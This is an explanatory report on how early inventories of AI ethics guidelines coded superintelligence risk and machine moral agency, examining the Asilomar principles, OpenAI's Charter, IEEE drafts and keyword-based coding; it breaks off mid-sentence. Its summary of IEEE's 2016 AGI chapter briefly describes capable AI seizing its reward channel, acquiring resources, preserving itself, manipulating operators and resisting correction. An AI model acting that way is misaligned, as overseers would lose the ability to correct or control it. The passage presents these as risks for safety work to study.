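# How inventories of AI ethics guidelines coded long-term risk and machine moral agency

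## What a guideline inventory is and how its coding works

AI ethics guidelines are published documents in which companies, governments, professional bodies or campaign groups set out how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. They go by many names, including principles, charters, codes and frameworks. Between 2018 and 2020, several research teams collected dozens of these documents, sorted their contents into categories and reported how often each category occurred. Such a study is an inventory, and the documents it covers are its corpus. Later writers have cited the counts as evidence of what the field agreed on and what it ignored.

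Some AI ethics guidelines cover the risk that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, and some cover the idea of a machine as a moral agent. Whether either subject appears in an inventory's results depends a good deal on how the researchers built their categories.

### Why the documents multiplied, and why people began to count them

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, links the growth of technology ethics to a series of scandals. Fraudulent stories spread widely on social media during the 2016 US presidential election. That same year, ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising, and that Google was helping the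 US Department of Defense analyse drone footage through Project Maven. Public hostility to the large technology companies grew until "techlash" became a word of the year. Many people in industry and universities blamed a lack of ethical training and principles among engineers, and many kinds of organisations began to write principles. In one set of 36 prominent documents that Green cites, the yearly number rose from two in 2014 to sixteen in 2018.

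These scandals concerned technology that companies had built or were building. People also worried about far more capable machines. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) lists "the possibility of existential threats" from superintelligence last among its concerns about AI, after algorithmic bias, failures of accountability and unemployment.

The same paper separates six motives for publishing a guideline document: doing good, gaining a competitive advantage, planning the issuer's own conduct, influencing others (for instance, to head off regulation), looking responsible, and looking like a leader. Green and other critics speak of "ethics-washing" when a company adopts the language of ethics to defuse criticism without changing what it does. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decision-making, made a similar point about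 its early collection. Its *Ethical AI guidelines* describes voluntary self-regulation as a popular means of avoiding regulation. A company that drafts principles to reassure its customers has little reason to bring up human extinction, so a low count for that subject may reflect the documents' purpose as much as their writers' beliefs.

By 2018 there were too many AI ethics documents for anyone to compare by eye. Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, recalled hearing about a new set of principles "every other day" (Berkman Klein Center interview, 2020). She noticed that some vocabulary recurred, but she could not tell how similar the documents were and wanted a standard for comparing them.

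Three inventories became the main references. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, to see whether a global agreement on ethical AI was emerging. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents in January 2020 and grouped 47 principles under a few themes. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, evaluated 22 guidelines in February 2020 and asked what they left out and whether they affected practice.

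### The steps of an inventory

Researchers first choose which documents to include, and this choice can change which kind of organization appears to write the most guidelines. Private companies were the largest group in AlgorithmWatch's early tally of 83 initiatives, with 22, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also puts them first. But of the 88 documents that Schiff and colleagues had gathered for their 2020 paper, 50 came from the public sector and only 20 from companies, probably because the collection included broad national AI strategies that discussed ethics substantially. The choice of documents can also affect how often a subject appears, including machine moral agency, which is connected with robotics. Hagendorff excluded guidelines on robotics, and he points out that issues connected with robotics are therefore bound to be scarce in his results.

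Researchers also choose a unit of analysis, the piece of text to which they attach their labels. If the unit is the whole document, they read all of it and note which topics occur anywhere. If it is the titled principle, they read the items that the issuer has listed as principles, and may not record a warning in the preamble or a later chapter. Keywords are the quickest unit. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), an early inventory of 27 proposals, used them. Anyone can repeat a keyword search and get the same answer, but the search will miss a paragraph about machines that escape human control if it contains none of the listed words.

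The labels, such as "privacy" or "liability", are called codes. In inductive coding, researchers start without a list and create a code whenever a passage seems to need one. In deductive coding, they fix the list beforehand, from earlier studies or ethical theory, and look only for what is on it. A fixed list makes documents easier to compare, but it has no code for subjects its designers did not think of, which inductive coding can catch.

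In practice, teams mix the two approaches. Jobin and colleagues labelled the texts inductively, then took their headings for ethical principles from the moral philosophy literature. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, drafted codes from a small number of documents and their own knowledge of the field. They tested the codes on two documents, revised them, tested them on two more, and settled on 25 topics for a corpus of 112. For each document, they also listed any topics that fitted none of the 25. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, started from a list based on past work and revised it as they read their 200 documents. They added a new principle only if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit an existing category. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it means that a subject that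 appears ten times or fewer cannot become a principle, however clearly those few documents state it.

An inductive reading can produce hundreds of labels, too many for a table, so the researchers then group related codes into themes and report the themes. Schiff and colleagues note in their 2021 review that a small set of topics can conflate distinct ideas, while a list that separates every idea grows too long to be useful. They add that most earlier work reduced the documents to between five and ten core topics because the researchers were looking for consensus, and that emphasizing consensus can hide both differences and omissions. This seems right, because a researcher who wants to know what the documents have in common will prefer broad headings, and broad headings produce high counts.

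An inventory needs a rule for deciding when a guideline covers a topic. Under simple present-or-absent coding, a passing phrase and a full chapter each add one to the count. Hagendorff ticked an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, with an exception for very short texts. Schiff and colleagues scored every topic 0, 1 or 2, for absent, minor or substantive. They judged "substantive" relative to the document's length, so one clear sentence in a single-page document could earn a 2. Two people coded each document separately and then met to settle their differences. Double coding guards against one reader's carelessness or idiosyncrasy, but not against a flaw in the topic list that both readers use.

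Finally, the researchers report their results, usually in a table that lists the themes and the number of documents under each. This table is the part that other people quote. Unless the researchers also publish their codes and the passages behind them, nobody outside the team can see what was grouped under a theme.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a corpus holds ten guideline documents. Eight contain something about safety, mostly that systems should be reliable and not injure anyone. Two of those eight also include a warning that very advanced AI could lead to human extinction, one at length and the other in a single sentence. Four teams code the same ten documents, each with its own rules.

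| Coding rule (invented example) | What the results table contains |
|---|---|
| Extinction has its own code, and any mention counts | Human extinction: 2 of 10 |
| Extinction has its own code, and only a full paragraph counts | Human extinction: 1 of 10 |
| Extinction is one of the codes under the theme "safety" | Safety: 8 of 10 |
| A subject needs at least three documents to get a code | No entry for extinction |

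The team that merged extinction into "safety" counted correctly, and its grouping is defensible, since a warning about extinction is a warning about safety. Eight is the right count of issuers that want AI not to hurt people. But the count would be eight whether none or all of those documents mentioned extinction, so a reader who has only the table cannot tell that two did. Nor can the reader tell whether the fourth team found nothing about extinction or found two documents that mentioned it and dropped them.

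Readers can easily misread an inventory in two opposite ways. They may take "safety: 8 of 10" as broad support for work against extinction, or they may see no heading for extinction among the themes and conclude that the documents do not deal with it.

### What counts as long-term risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this report, "long-term risk" means catastrophic or existential risk from AGI, superintelligence or other very capable AI.

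In the narrow sense, "long-term risk" means risk from machines that match or surpass people, but researchers also use "long-term" more broadly. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, have one category for documents mainly concerned with future systems, such as sentient AI, superintelligence and AGI whose aims diverge from human ones. Their category for documents with both short-term and long-term concerns covers existential risks, but also environmental sustainability and the displacement of workers. Gradual damage to the climate or the labour market may be grave and last for generations, but it does not depend on such machines. A count of "long-term concerns" that includes it therefore does not measure long-term risk in the narrow sense. The term also does not imply a date, so someone who expects superintelligence within five years is still worried about long-term risk.

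### Four questions about machines and morality

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does. An artificial moral agent, in the broad sense that suits the guideline documents, is a machine that makes moral decisions, follows moral rules itself or has to answer for its conduct. Some philosophers require more. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), which eventually held 173 guidelines, mentions research on machines as "explicit moral actors", able to reach plausible moral judgements on their own and give reasons for them. Its editors add that most of the guidelines they collected have nothing to do with such machines and are closer to business ethics. Low counts for machine moral agency are therefore unsurprising. Deciding which passages concern it takes care, because guideline authors often mix four separate questions.

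A hospital robot can illustrate them. Its designers have given it a rule for dividing a limited supply of painkillers between patients.

The robot acts morally in a weak sense, since it applies a rule with moral content. It is harder to say whether it understands the rule or could see that the rule was unjust in a particular case, and philosophers disagree about how much of this a moral agent needs.

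If a patient suffers needlessly, most people would blame the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer rather than the machine. A machine might be good at applying moral rules and still be an absurd target for blame, as a well-trained guide dog would be.

Legal personhood is the standing to have rights and duties in law, such as the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, though they have no feelings or conscience apart from those of the people in them. A legislature could grant a robot some form of legal personhood just so that an insurance fund in the robot's name would pay injured patients, and nobody would have to believe the robot was guilty of anything.

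A moral patient is a being that can be wronged because its interests count morally, whether or not it can act morally itself. Infants are the standard example, and many philosophers would add animals. Someone who smashes a robot wrongs its owner, but wrongs the robot only if it has interests of its own, which on most views requires some capacity for experience.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An infant is a legal person and a moral patient but not a moral agent, and a company is a legal person but, on most accounts, not a moral patient. Yet a single theme can include remarks on several of these questions, or the remarks can be scattered under headings where readers would not think to look. Under the theme of responsibility, Jobin and colleagues report a disagreement over whether AI should be accountable in a human-like way or whether only humans can ultimately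 be responsible. Under dignity, they report that one document reserves dignity for humans and denies it to robots. The disagreement about accountability concerns blame, while the remark about dignity is closer to the question of who can be wronged.

The number of guidelines that mention long-term risk is a fair guide to how many issuers were worried about it, because hardly any guideline favours extinction. Counting mentions is less informative for machine agency, because guidelines argue both for and against legal personhood for robots. If three of the ten invented documents discussed legal personhood, one for and two against, the entry "legal personhood: 3 of 10" would correctly measure attention, but in a table of principles it would look like three endorsements. To avoid that, a coding scheme has to record each document's position as well as its subject.

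## What the guideline documents said about superintelligence and machine agency

Between 2016 and 2019, several issuers wrote about very capable AI or machines as moral agents in their guidelines. The passages range from a seven-page chapter to a footnote that a researcher recording only titled principles would miss.

### The Asilomar principles

The best-known passages on long-term risk are in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, drew them up with AI researchers and company leaders at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The first five of the 23 principles concern research and the next thirteen come under "Ethics and Values". The last five come under "Longer-term Issues". Each of these is a single sentence, and together they run to about 120 words:

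- Principle 19, "Capability Caution": nobody should make strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, because there is no consensus.
- Principle 20, "Importance": advanced AI could be a "profound change in the history of life on Earth" and needs care and resources to match.
- Principle 21, "Risks": people must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact.
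- Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement": AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself needs strict safety and control measures.
- Principle 23, "Common Good": developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not for one state or organisation, and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

Existential risk appears only in principle 21 and superintelligence only in principle 23. None of the 23 principles contains the term AGI. Principle 10, in the "Ethics and Values" group, addresses much the same danger by stating that the goals of highly autonomous systems should reliably match human values. A coder who relied on the group headings would code it separately from the other five.

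The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar AI Principles were drafted. Staff compiled opinions from existing reports, merged those that overlapped and surveyed the attendees in advance. At the conference, small groups revised the list, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it.

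A threshold like that favours mild wording, which people can support for very different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19 because he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything. But he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he worried more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the same principle because he thinks safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

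Principle 21 met similar reservations. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about it. Weld endorsed it, again uneasily. He pointed out that a trading system at Knight Capital had lost $440 million in 45 minutes, although it was far less intelligent than Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, which has never hurt anyone. In his view, the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its power to act.

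Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, objected to the word "commensurate" in Principle 21, which describes how the response to a risk should relate to the risk itself. He imagined a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%. Someone who goes by probability would ignore it, while someone who goes by the size of the damage would rank it near the top. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about 75 lives in a world of 7.5 billion people, or vastly more if future generations count. The principle's phrase "expected impact" suggests multiplying, but Lin worried that very large numbers would then always dominate the result.

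Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI, found principle 21 too weak. Conn quotes his complaint that it mentions existential risk without giving the notion any content. He also thought attention should go where it does the most good, which may not be the largest risk. His own version would have warned that machines with general abilities at or above the human level pose "enormous global accident risks" if people mishandle them. Weld seems unlikely to have endorsed that version. Support for principle 21 therefore shows that someone accepts planning for existential risk, but is only weak evidence that they think the risk is high.

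### OpenAI and Beijing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is entirely about AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of its four principles, "Long-term safety", is about ninety words long. In it, OpenAI commits to the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other developers to use the results. OpenAI also worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. If another project that shares its values and its concern for safety comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

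The Charter does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". But OpenAI offers in it to give up its own project and assist a rival, so the company evidently thinks a great deal is at stake, and it would be odd to code the passage as ordinary product safety. The Asilomar principles were addressed to everyone who works on AI, while the Charter consists mostly of OpenAI's promises about its own conduct. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift in OpenAI's newer principles from safety and long-term risk towards the economic and social effects of AI.

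The Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several Chinese universities and institutes released in May 2019, end with a principle called "Long-term Planning". It encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and calls for strategic designs that will keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The principle clearly endorses the concern about these risks, but it is milder than the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for strict controls on self-improving systems.

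### The IEEE chapter and its disappearance

The longest treatment of the subject is in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) released for public comment. Over a hundred experts wrote it in committees, one of which dealt with AGI and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI). That committee's chapter, the fourth of eight, fills pages 49 to 55 and covers four issues.

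The committee starts with the risk that an AI system will pursue an imprecisely specified objective in ways its designers did not want. Drawing on earlier research, it describes systems with an incentive to seize control of the channel that delivers their reward. Sufficiently capable systems are also likely to try to acquire resources and preserve themselves unless their objective explicitly discourages it. Such behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

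Developers may also find it difficult to add safety afterwards. The committee compares AI with the programming language C, whose designers chose a memory-saving way to mark the end of a piece of text. This left programs open to buffer overflow attacks, which were still among the most common and damaging decades later. Developers of highly capable AI should therefore choose methods that make a system easy to align from the start, and treat confinement and monitoring as a backup. By this standard, a system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not "safe by design", even if restrictions prevent it from acting on them.

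The committee also expects researchers to face harder ethical questions as systems improve, and it recommends independent review boards. It calls for a special review if, for example, a system rapidly improves itself or resists its operators' attempts to correct it. The committee compares the possible effect of future AI to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It asks researchers to share safety work openly but to weigh the risks before publishing other results.

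The whole chapter is about avoiding a very bad outcome from very capable AI, but the committee never uses the words "existential" or "extinction" in it. The chapter closes with a norm from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), that whoever builds superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Asilomar principle 23 has nearly the same wording. Counting the two documents separately in an inventory is correct, but their agreement on this point is not independent, because both versions come from the same sentence in Bostrom's book.

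The AGI chapter is missing from the first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019. According to the acknowledgements, IEEE could not include the work of three committees "for timing reasons". The other two committees dealt with autonomous weapons and extended reality. All three chapters might appear later, once they had passed review. The AGI committee still had its two chairs, so IEEE did not omit the chapter because it considered the subject unimportant. The executive summary still contains a warning about "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", but "long-term" is used broadly there and could refer to almost anything. A research team that had the 2019 edition in its corpus, but not the 2016 draft, missed the fullest discussion of long-term risk in any of these guidelines, regardless of its coding rules.

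### Two official bodies that set the subject aside

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a US government report from October 2016, discusses superintelligence but concludes that long-term concerns about it should have little influence on current policy. The National Science and Technology Council committee that wrote the report agreed with the prevailing view among industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems. Under a rule that counts any mention of superintelligence, the report would score the same as the Asilomar principles.

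The December 2018 draft guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had a subsection on potential longer-term concerns, with artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI as examples. The group acknowledged that its members disagreed about the subsection. The final version of April 2019 has only a short paragraph on the subject, which advises keeping hypothetical long-term concerns in mind because of possible "unknown unknowns". The group moved the examples to a footnote, which lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as things that some people regard as long-term concerns and many others consider unrealistic.

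The main text gives the concern weak support, and the footnote reports a dispute about it. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether the guidelines cover long-term risk, though a rule requiring substantial discussion would favor marking them as not covering it. The footnote also lists artificial moral agents alongside superintelligence, although a machine could follow moral rules without being especially capable.

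### Machines that follow rules or answer for harm

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a professional association of researchers, made the boldest claim about machine agency. Most of its 2017 guidelines tell members how to behave, but the ninth and last article, as quoted in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, requires AI to follow the guidelines as members do "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

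The article applies moral rules to machines themselves, which goes beyond requiring engineers to build safe machines. The meaning of "quasi-member" is unclear. It could be a metaphor for a machine that people accept in daily life, or hint at some form of legal standing. Read literally, the article also has an odd result. The guidelines ask researchers to keep improving themselves, so an AI that followed them in the same way would have to pursue self-improvement, which the Asilomar principles would place under strict control.

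IEEE's experts went partway in the same direction, in two passages about how machines should behave rather than about blame. In the 2016 draft, IEEE's weapons committee complained that professional codes often fail to hold the "artifacts and agents" that members create to the same standards as the members themselves. In the 2019 edition, IEEE argues that if machines take part in human communities as "quasi-autonomous agents", people must be able to expect them to follow the community's social and moral norms.

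Sage, a British maker of accounting software, attributed something close to blame to AI. One of its five principles from 2017 is that AI must be held to account, and so must its users. The company explained that people come to trust an AI after a few useful interactions, and that AI should therefore be accountable for its actions and decisions, as humans are. Sage probably did not mean that a chatbot can be guilty, but its wording makes the machine accountable, and a coder working from the text has good reason to record it that way.

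In its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option listed was to create, in the long run, a specific legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament asked for a study of this option but did not propose granting the status. It held that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also noted, in a recital, that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

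### Denials of machine agency

Other issuers brought up machine agency in order to reject it, and they did so on quite different grounds.

In the 2017 wording that *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* reproduces, IBM predicted that its "cognitive systems" will not realistically attain "consciousness or independent agency". IBM used this prediction to support its preference for AI that assists people. The statement contains no guidance on how to treat a machine with independent agency if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

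IEEE recommended in the second version of its guidelines, from 2017, that autonomous systems should not have rights and privileges equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future", and that they should always remain subordinate to human judgement and control. It kept both recommendations in 2019, under the principle of human rights. Only the recommendation on rights is limited to the foreseeable future. It also leaves room for weaker rights, although IEEE states elsewhere in the 2019 edition that these systems should be subject to property law.

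A group of experts convened in 2010 by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council wrote five principles of robotics. One is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The experts regarded robots as tools and products, so people are to blame for a harmful robot just as they are for a faulty car.

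UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, adopted this reasoning in its ten principles of 2017, one of which bans attributing responsibility to robots. Unions have a practical interest in such a rule, because an employer who could blame a machine for an injury might avoid paying for it. The research council's experts and UNI both answer no to the question that the Parliament wanted the Commission to study.

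### Sentience and moral weight

A few passages concern moral patients, the beings that can be wronged. The Montreal Declaration, which grew out of a public consultation at the University of Montreal, recommended promoting the well-being of "all sentient creatures". *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* quotes the accompanying definition, which covers any being able to feel pleasure, pain or emotions. That clearly includes animals, but it would include a machine only if the machine could feel, and the definition leaves open whether any ever will. Either way, a coder should not count the passage as support for machine agency.

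The IEEE draft of 2016 raises the possibility more directly. Its AGI committee mentions the "moral weight" of certain AI systems, or of simulations they may produce, among the ethical issues that researchers may face. The remark takes up part of one sentence, and the committee makes no recommendation about it beyond general advice on review boards. The Future of Life Institute also left the matter open. Its Principle 2 calls for research funding on difficult questions, including what "legal and ethical status" AI should have. The question appears in a bullet point about the values AI should have, seventeen principles before the group on longer-term issues.

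### The passages side by side

In the table, "endorses" means the issuer accepts the concern or claim, and "sets aside" means it mentions a concern to argue against acting on it now.

| Document | Passage | Subject | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles, 2017 | Principles 19–23, one sentence each | Superintelligence, existential risk, self-improving AI | Endorses |
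| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | "Long-term safety", one of four principles | Safety of AGI, danger of a race | Endorses |
| IEEE, draft, 2016 | Chapter 4, seven pages | AGI and superintelligence | Endorses |
| IEEE, first edition, 2019 | Note in the acknowledgements on the missing chapter | AGI and superintelligence | Takes no position |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Final principle | Risks of AGI and superintelligence | Endorses research and planning |
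| US government report, 2016 | Discussion of general AI | Superintelligence | Sets aside |
| EU expert group, final guidelines, 2019 | Short paragraph and footnote | Long-term concerns, including artificial moral agents | Faint support in the text, both views in the footnote |
| Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | Article 9, the last | AI that follows ethical rules itself | Endorses |
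| Sage, 2017 | One of five principles | Accountability of AI | Endorses, for users as well |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Last in a list of options | Legal personhood for robots | Asks for a study |
| IBM, 2017 | Statement in its principles | Consciousness and independent agency | Rejects, as a prediction |
| IEEE, version 2, 2017, and first edition, 2019 | Recommendation on human rights | Rights for AI equal to human rights | Rejects for the foreseeable future |
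| UK research council's experts, 2010 | One of five principles | Robots as responsible agents | Rejects |
| UNI Global Union, 2017 | One of ten principles | Responsibility of robots | Rejects |
| Montreal Declaration, 2017 | Principle on well-being | Sentient creatures as moral patients | Endorses for any being that can feel |
| IEEE, draft, 2016 | Part of a sentence in chapter 4 | Moral weight of AI systems | Leaves open |
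| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles, 2017 | Research question in principle 2 | Legal and ethical status of AI | Leaves open |

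## Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018): keyword counting with a category for AGI

Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made one of the first inventories, and they gave AGI and superintelligence a category of their own. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* presents their analysis of 27 guideline documents and a public website for searching and comparing the texts. They argued that no set of principles is complete and that people should combine the documents rather than adopt any one of them. Because they wanted to combine the documents rather than find a consensus, a subject that only a few issuers raise was still worth recording, which may be why AGI got its own category.

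### The documents and the topics

Thirteen of the 27 documents came from universities, professional bodies and other non-profit groups, ten from companies and four from governments. The researchers looked for documents that list their principles item by item, and left out technical standards and traditional principles of robotics. They took the text directly related to the issuer's points from each document, usually the titles of the principles, and added explanatory text where a title was unclear. They took only the general principles from the second version of IEEE's guidelines, so the AGI chapter that IEEE's experts had drafted in 2016 could not affect the result.

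The researchers then chose ten topics and a list of keywords for each.

| Topic | Number of hand-picked keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 11 | well-being, dignity, human right |
| Collaboration | 4 | partnership, dialogue |
| Share | 5 | equity, inequality |
| Fairness | 5 | justice, bias |
| Transparency | 7 | explainable, audit |
| Privacy | 7 | personal information, informed |
| Security | 5 | cyberattack, confidential |
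| Safety | 8 | test, human control |
| Accountability | 2 | accountability, responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | 3 | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence |

A document counts as covering a topic if it contains any of the topic's keywords. Its "topic coverage" is the percentage of the ten topics that it covers, so a document with none of the AGI keywords can score at most 90%. This measure gives AGI the same weight as privacy or fairness, which is a judgement about what a set of principles should contain.

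The German software company SAP's principles ranked tenth by keywords but only joint fourteenth by topics. SAP had written at length about collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, but had apparently left out sharing, accountability and AGI. The researchers add that a missing topic may just reflect a different emphasis, which seems a fair reading for a company that sells accounting and logistics software.

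### Extending the lists with word2vec

Issuers use different words for the same thing, so the team extended its lists with word2vec. This method gives each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are.

For each hand-picked keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this measure. They read down the ranking until they reached a word with an obviously different meaning, and dropped that word and everything below it. They also added some phrases with similar meanings. "Fairness" gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". Opposites such as "fair" and "unfair" often have similar vectors because they turn up in similar sentences. This helps a search for a topic, but it also prevents the search from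 separating support from opposition.

Using the extended lists, the researchers found considerably more topics in the documents and concluded that the analysis was more accurate. That is plausible for a word like "fairness", where the additions are mostly other forms of the same word. But extra matches can also be false, and the paper reports no comparison with human readers.

The extension may have done little for AGI in particular. The researchers used word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news, and in American newspapers "AGI" has usually meant adjusted gross income, a figure on a tax return. Word2vec gives each word one vector for all its meanings. If a tax term came first in the ranking for "AGI", the researchers' rule would have ended the list there.

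### What the three AGI keywords catch and miss

The hand-picked keyword list for AGI/ASI omits "ASI", "artificial general intelligence", "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic" and "self-improvement".

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles count as mentioning AGI only because principle 23 contains the word "superintelligence". None of the three keywords appears in principle 21, on existential risk, or principle 22, on self-improving AI. If the participants at Asilomar had voted down principle 23, the best-known guideline on existential risk would have scored zero for AGI on the hand-picked list.

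The team also coloured its chart by how often a topic's terms appeared, which gives more information than a simple mark but does not solve this problem. OpenAI's Charter would score high because it uses the term AGI throughout, while the Asilomar principles have only one match across all five of their longer-term principles.

Two Chinese documents from 2019, both too late for the 2018 corpus, show how much a keyword count can depend on one word. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), released on 25 May, end with a principle on AGI and superintelligence. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued its *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) on 17 June. In English translation, its last principle calls for continued research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI" and for keeping AI beneficial to society. The two principles recommend nearly the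 same thing, but only the Beijing one contains a keyword. A human coder would notice the resemblance, but might still hesitate over the national principle, since "increasingly advanced AI" need not mean superintelligence.

Keyword matching also produces the opposite error, because a document that mentions AGI to dismiss it counts as covering the topic. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, object to extreme positions in the debate about AI, both hopeful and fearful. The full title continues "not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". Under the 2018 rule, the title alone would earn two marks, for accountability and for AGI/ASI, although its point is that people should attend to accountability instead of AGI. Recording each document's stance would help, but it would take care here, because Loi and colleagues reject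 a way of talking about the future, not all concern with it. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously.

A longer list of AGI keywords would catch more passages, but some additions would also produce false matches. The researchers note that "self-improvement" is a dangerous trait of advanced AI in the Asilomar principles and a duty of human researchers in the Japanese guidelines. Adding it would therefore catch Asilomar principle 22 but also an article about professional development. They found the same problem with "race", which refers to an arms race in one document and to ethnicity in another. "Existential" would have been a safer addition, because guideline authors rarely use it for anything except existential risk.

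These faults are easy to find because the team published its hand-picked keywords. Others can dispute or add keywords, and can run the same keyword count on hundreds of new documents in minutes.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu report that most of the 27 documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence, so at most 13 did. At least two must have, since the Asilomar principles contain "superintelligence" and OpenAI's Charter contains "AGI". Because one keyword was enough to count as coverage, the finding is about which issuers used these terms, and is weaker evidence about which of them worried about the risk.

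### Machine agency had no topic

None of the ten topics was about machines as moral agents. The paper also excluded traditional sets of robotics principles, such as the British research council's 2010 principles, from its 27 documents. This made the subject even scarcer, because much of the argument over whether a machine can be responsible for harm had been about robots.

The corpus did include some passages on machine agency, but the keyword rule could count opposing positions towards the same topic. UNI Global Union's ban on attributing responsibility to robots counts towards accountability because it contains the word "responsibility". Sage's statement that AI should be accountable for its actions also counts towards accountability, if the extended keyword list includes "accountable".

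The Montreal Declaration's concern for the well-being of all sentient creatures falls under humanity because "well-being" is a keyword for that category, although the passage is meant to cover more than humans. IEEE's recommendation against giving autonomous systems rights equal to human rights also falls under humanity, because it contains the words "human rights". None of the hand-picked keywords match IBM's denial that its systems will attain consciousness or independent agency, or the Japanese society's demand that AI follow its guidelines as members do.

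The researchers quote all four of these last passages in a single paragraph on the "unique perspectives" of different organisations, as signs of the diversity of the AI community. The paragraph adds information about machine agency that the charts lack, but the researchers must have found the passages by reading, since none of their keywords targeted such views. They do not say how they chose these four, so the paragraph cannot show how common such views were. It also presents each view as peculiar to one organisation, although IEEE and IBM were both pushing back against ideas of machine standing that the Japanese society had partly embraced. Coding by stance would have put the three on one scale.

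### From recommendations to new principles

One of the paper's three closing recommendations is that universities and companies should pay more attention to safety, because many AI companies "have not taken this seriously". That is a harsh conclusion to draw from a comparison of published principles, since a company can test its products without mentioning safety in its principles, and the paper itself warns earlier that a missing topic may only reflect a different emphasis.

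The paper also recommends long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, so that people can prepare for the risks. The keyword count supports the premise that few documents did this, but it doesn't establish that they should, and the US government report of 2016 had taken the opposite view. Zeng soon had a chance to follow this recommendation as lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*.

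The researchers also call for a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles that treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". One document in their corpus, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, already had this aim. It was published on a website of their own institute and covered eight of the ten topics, though without much detail. The recommendation goes well beyond the counts, which cannot show that future AI will be alive or that its interests will matter morally.

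Zeng and Lu later worked the idea out with Kang Sun in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. The three drafters define AGI and superintelligence as forms of life. They then assign duties in both directions:

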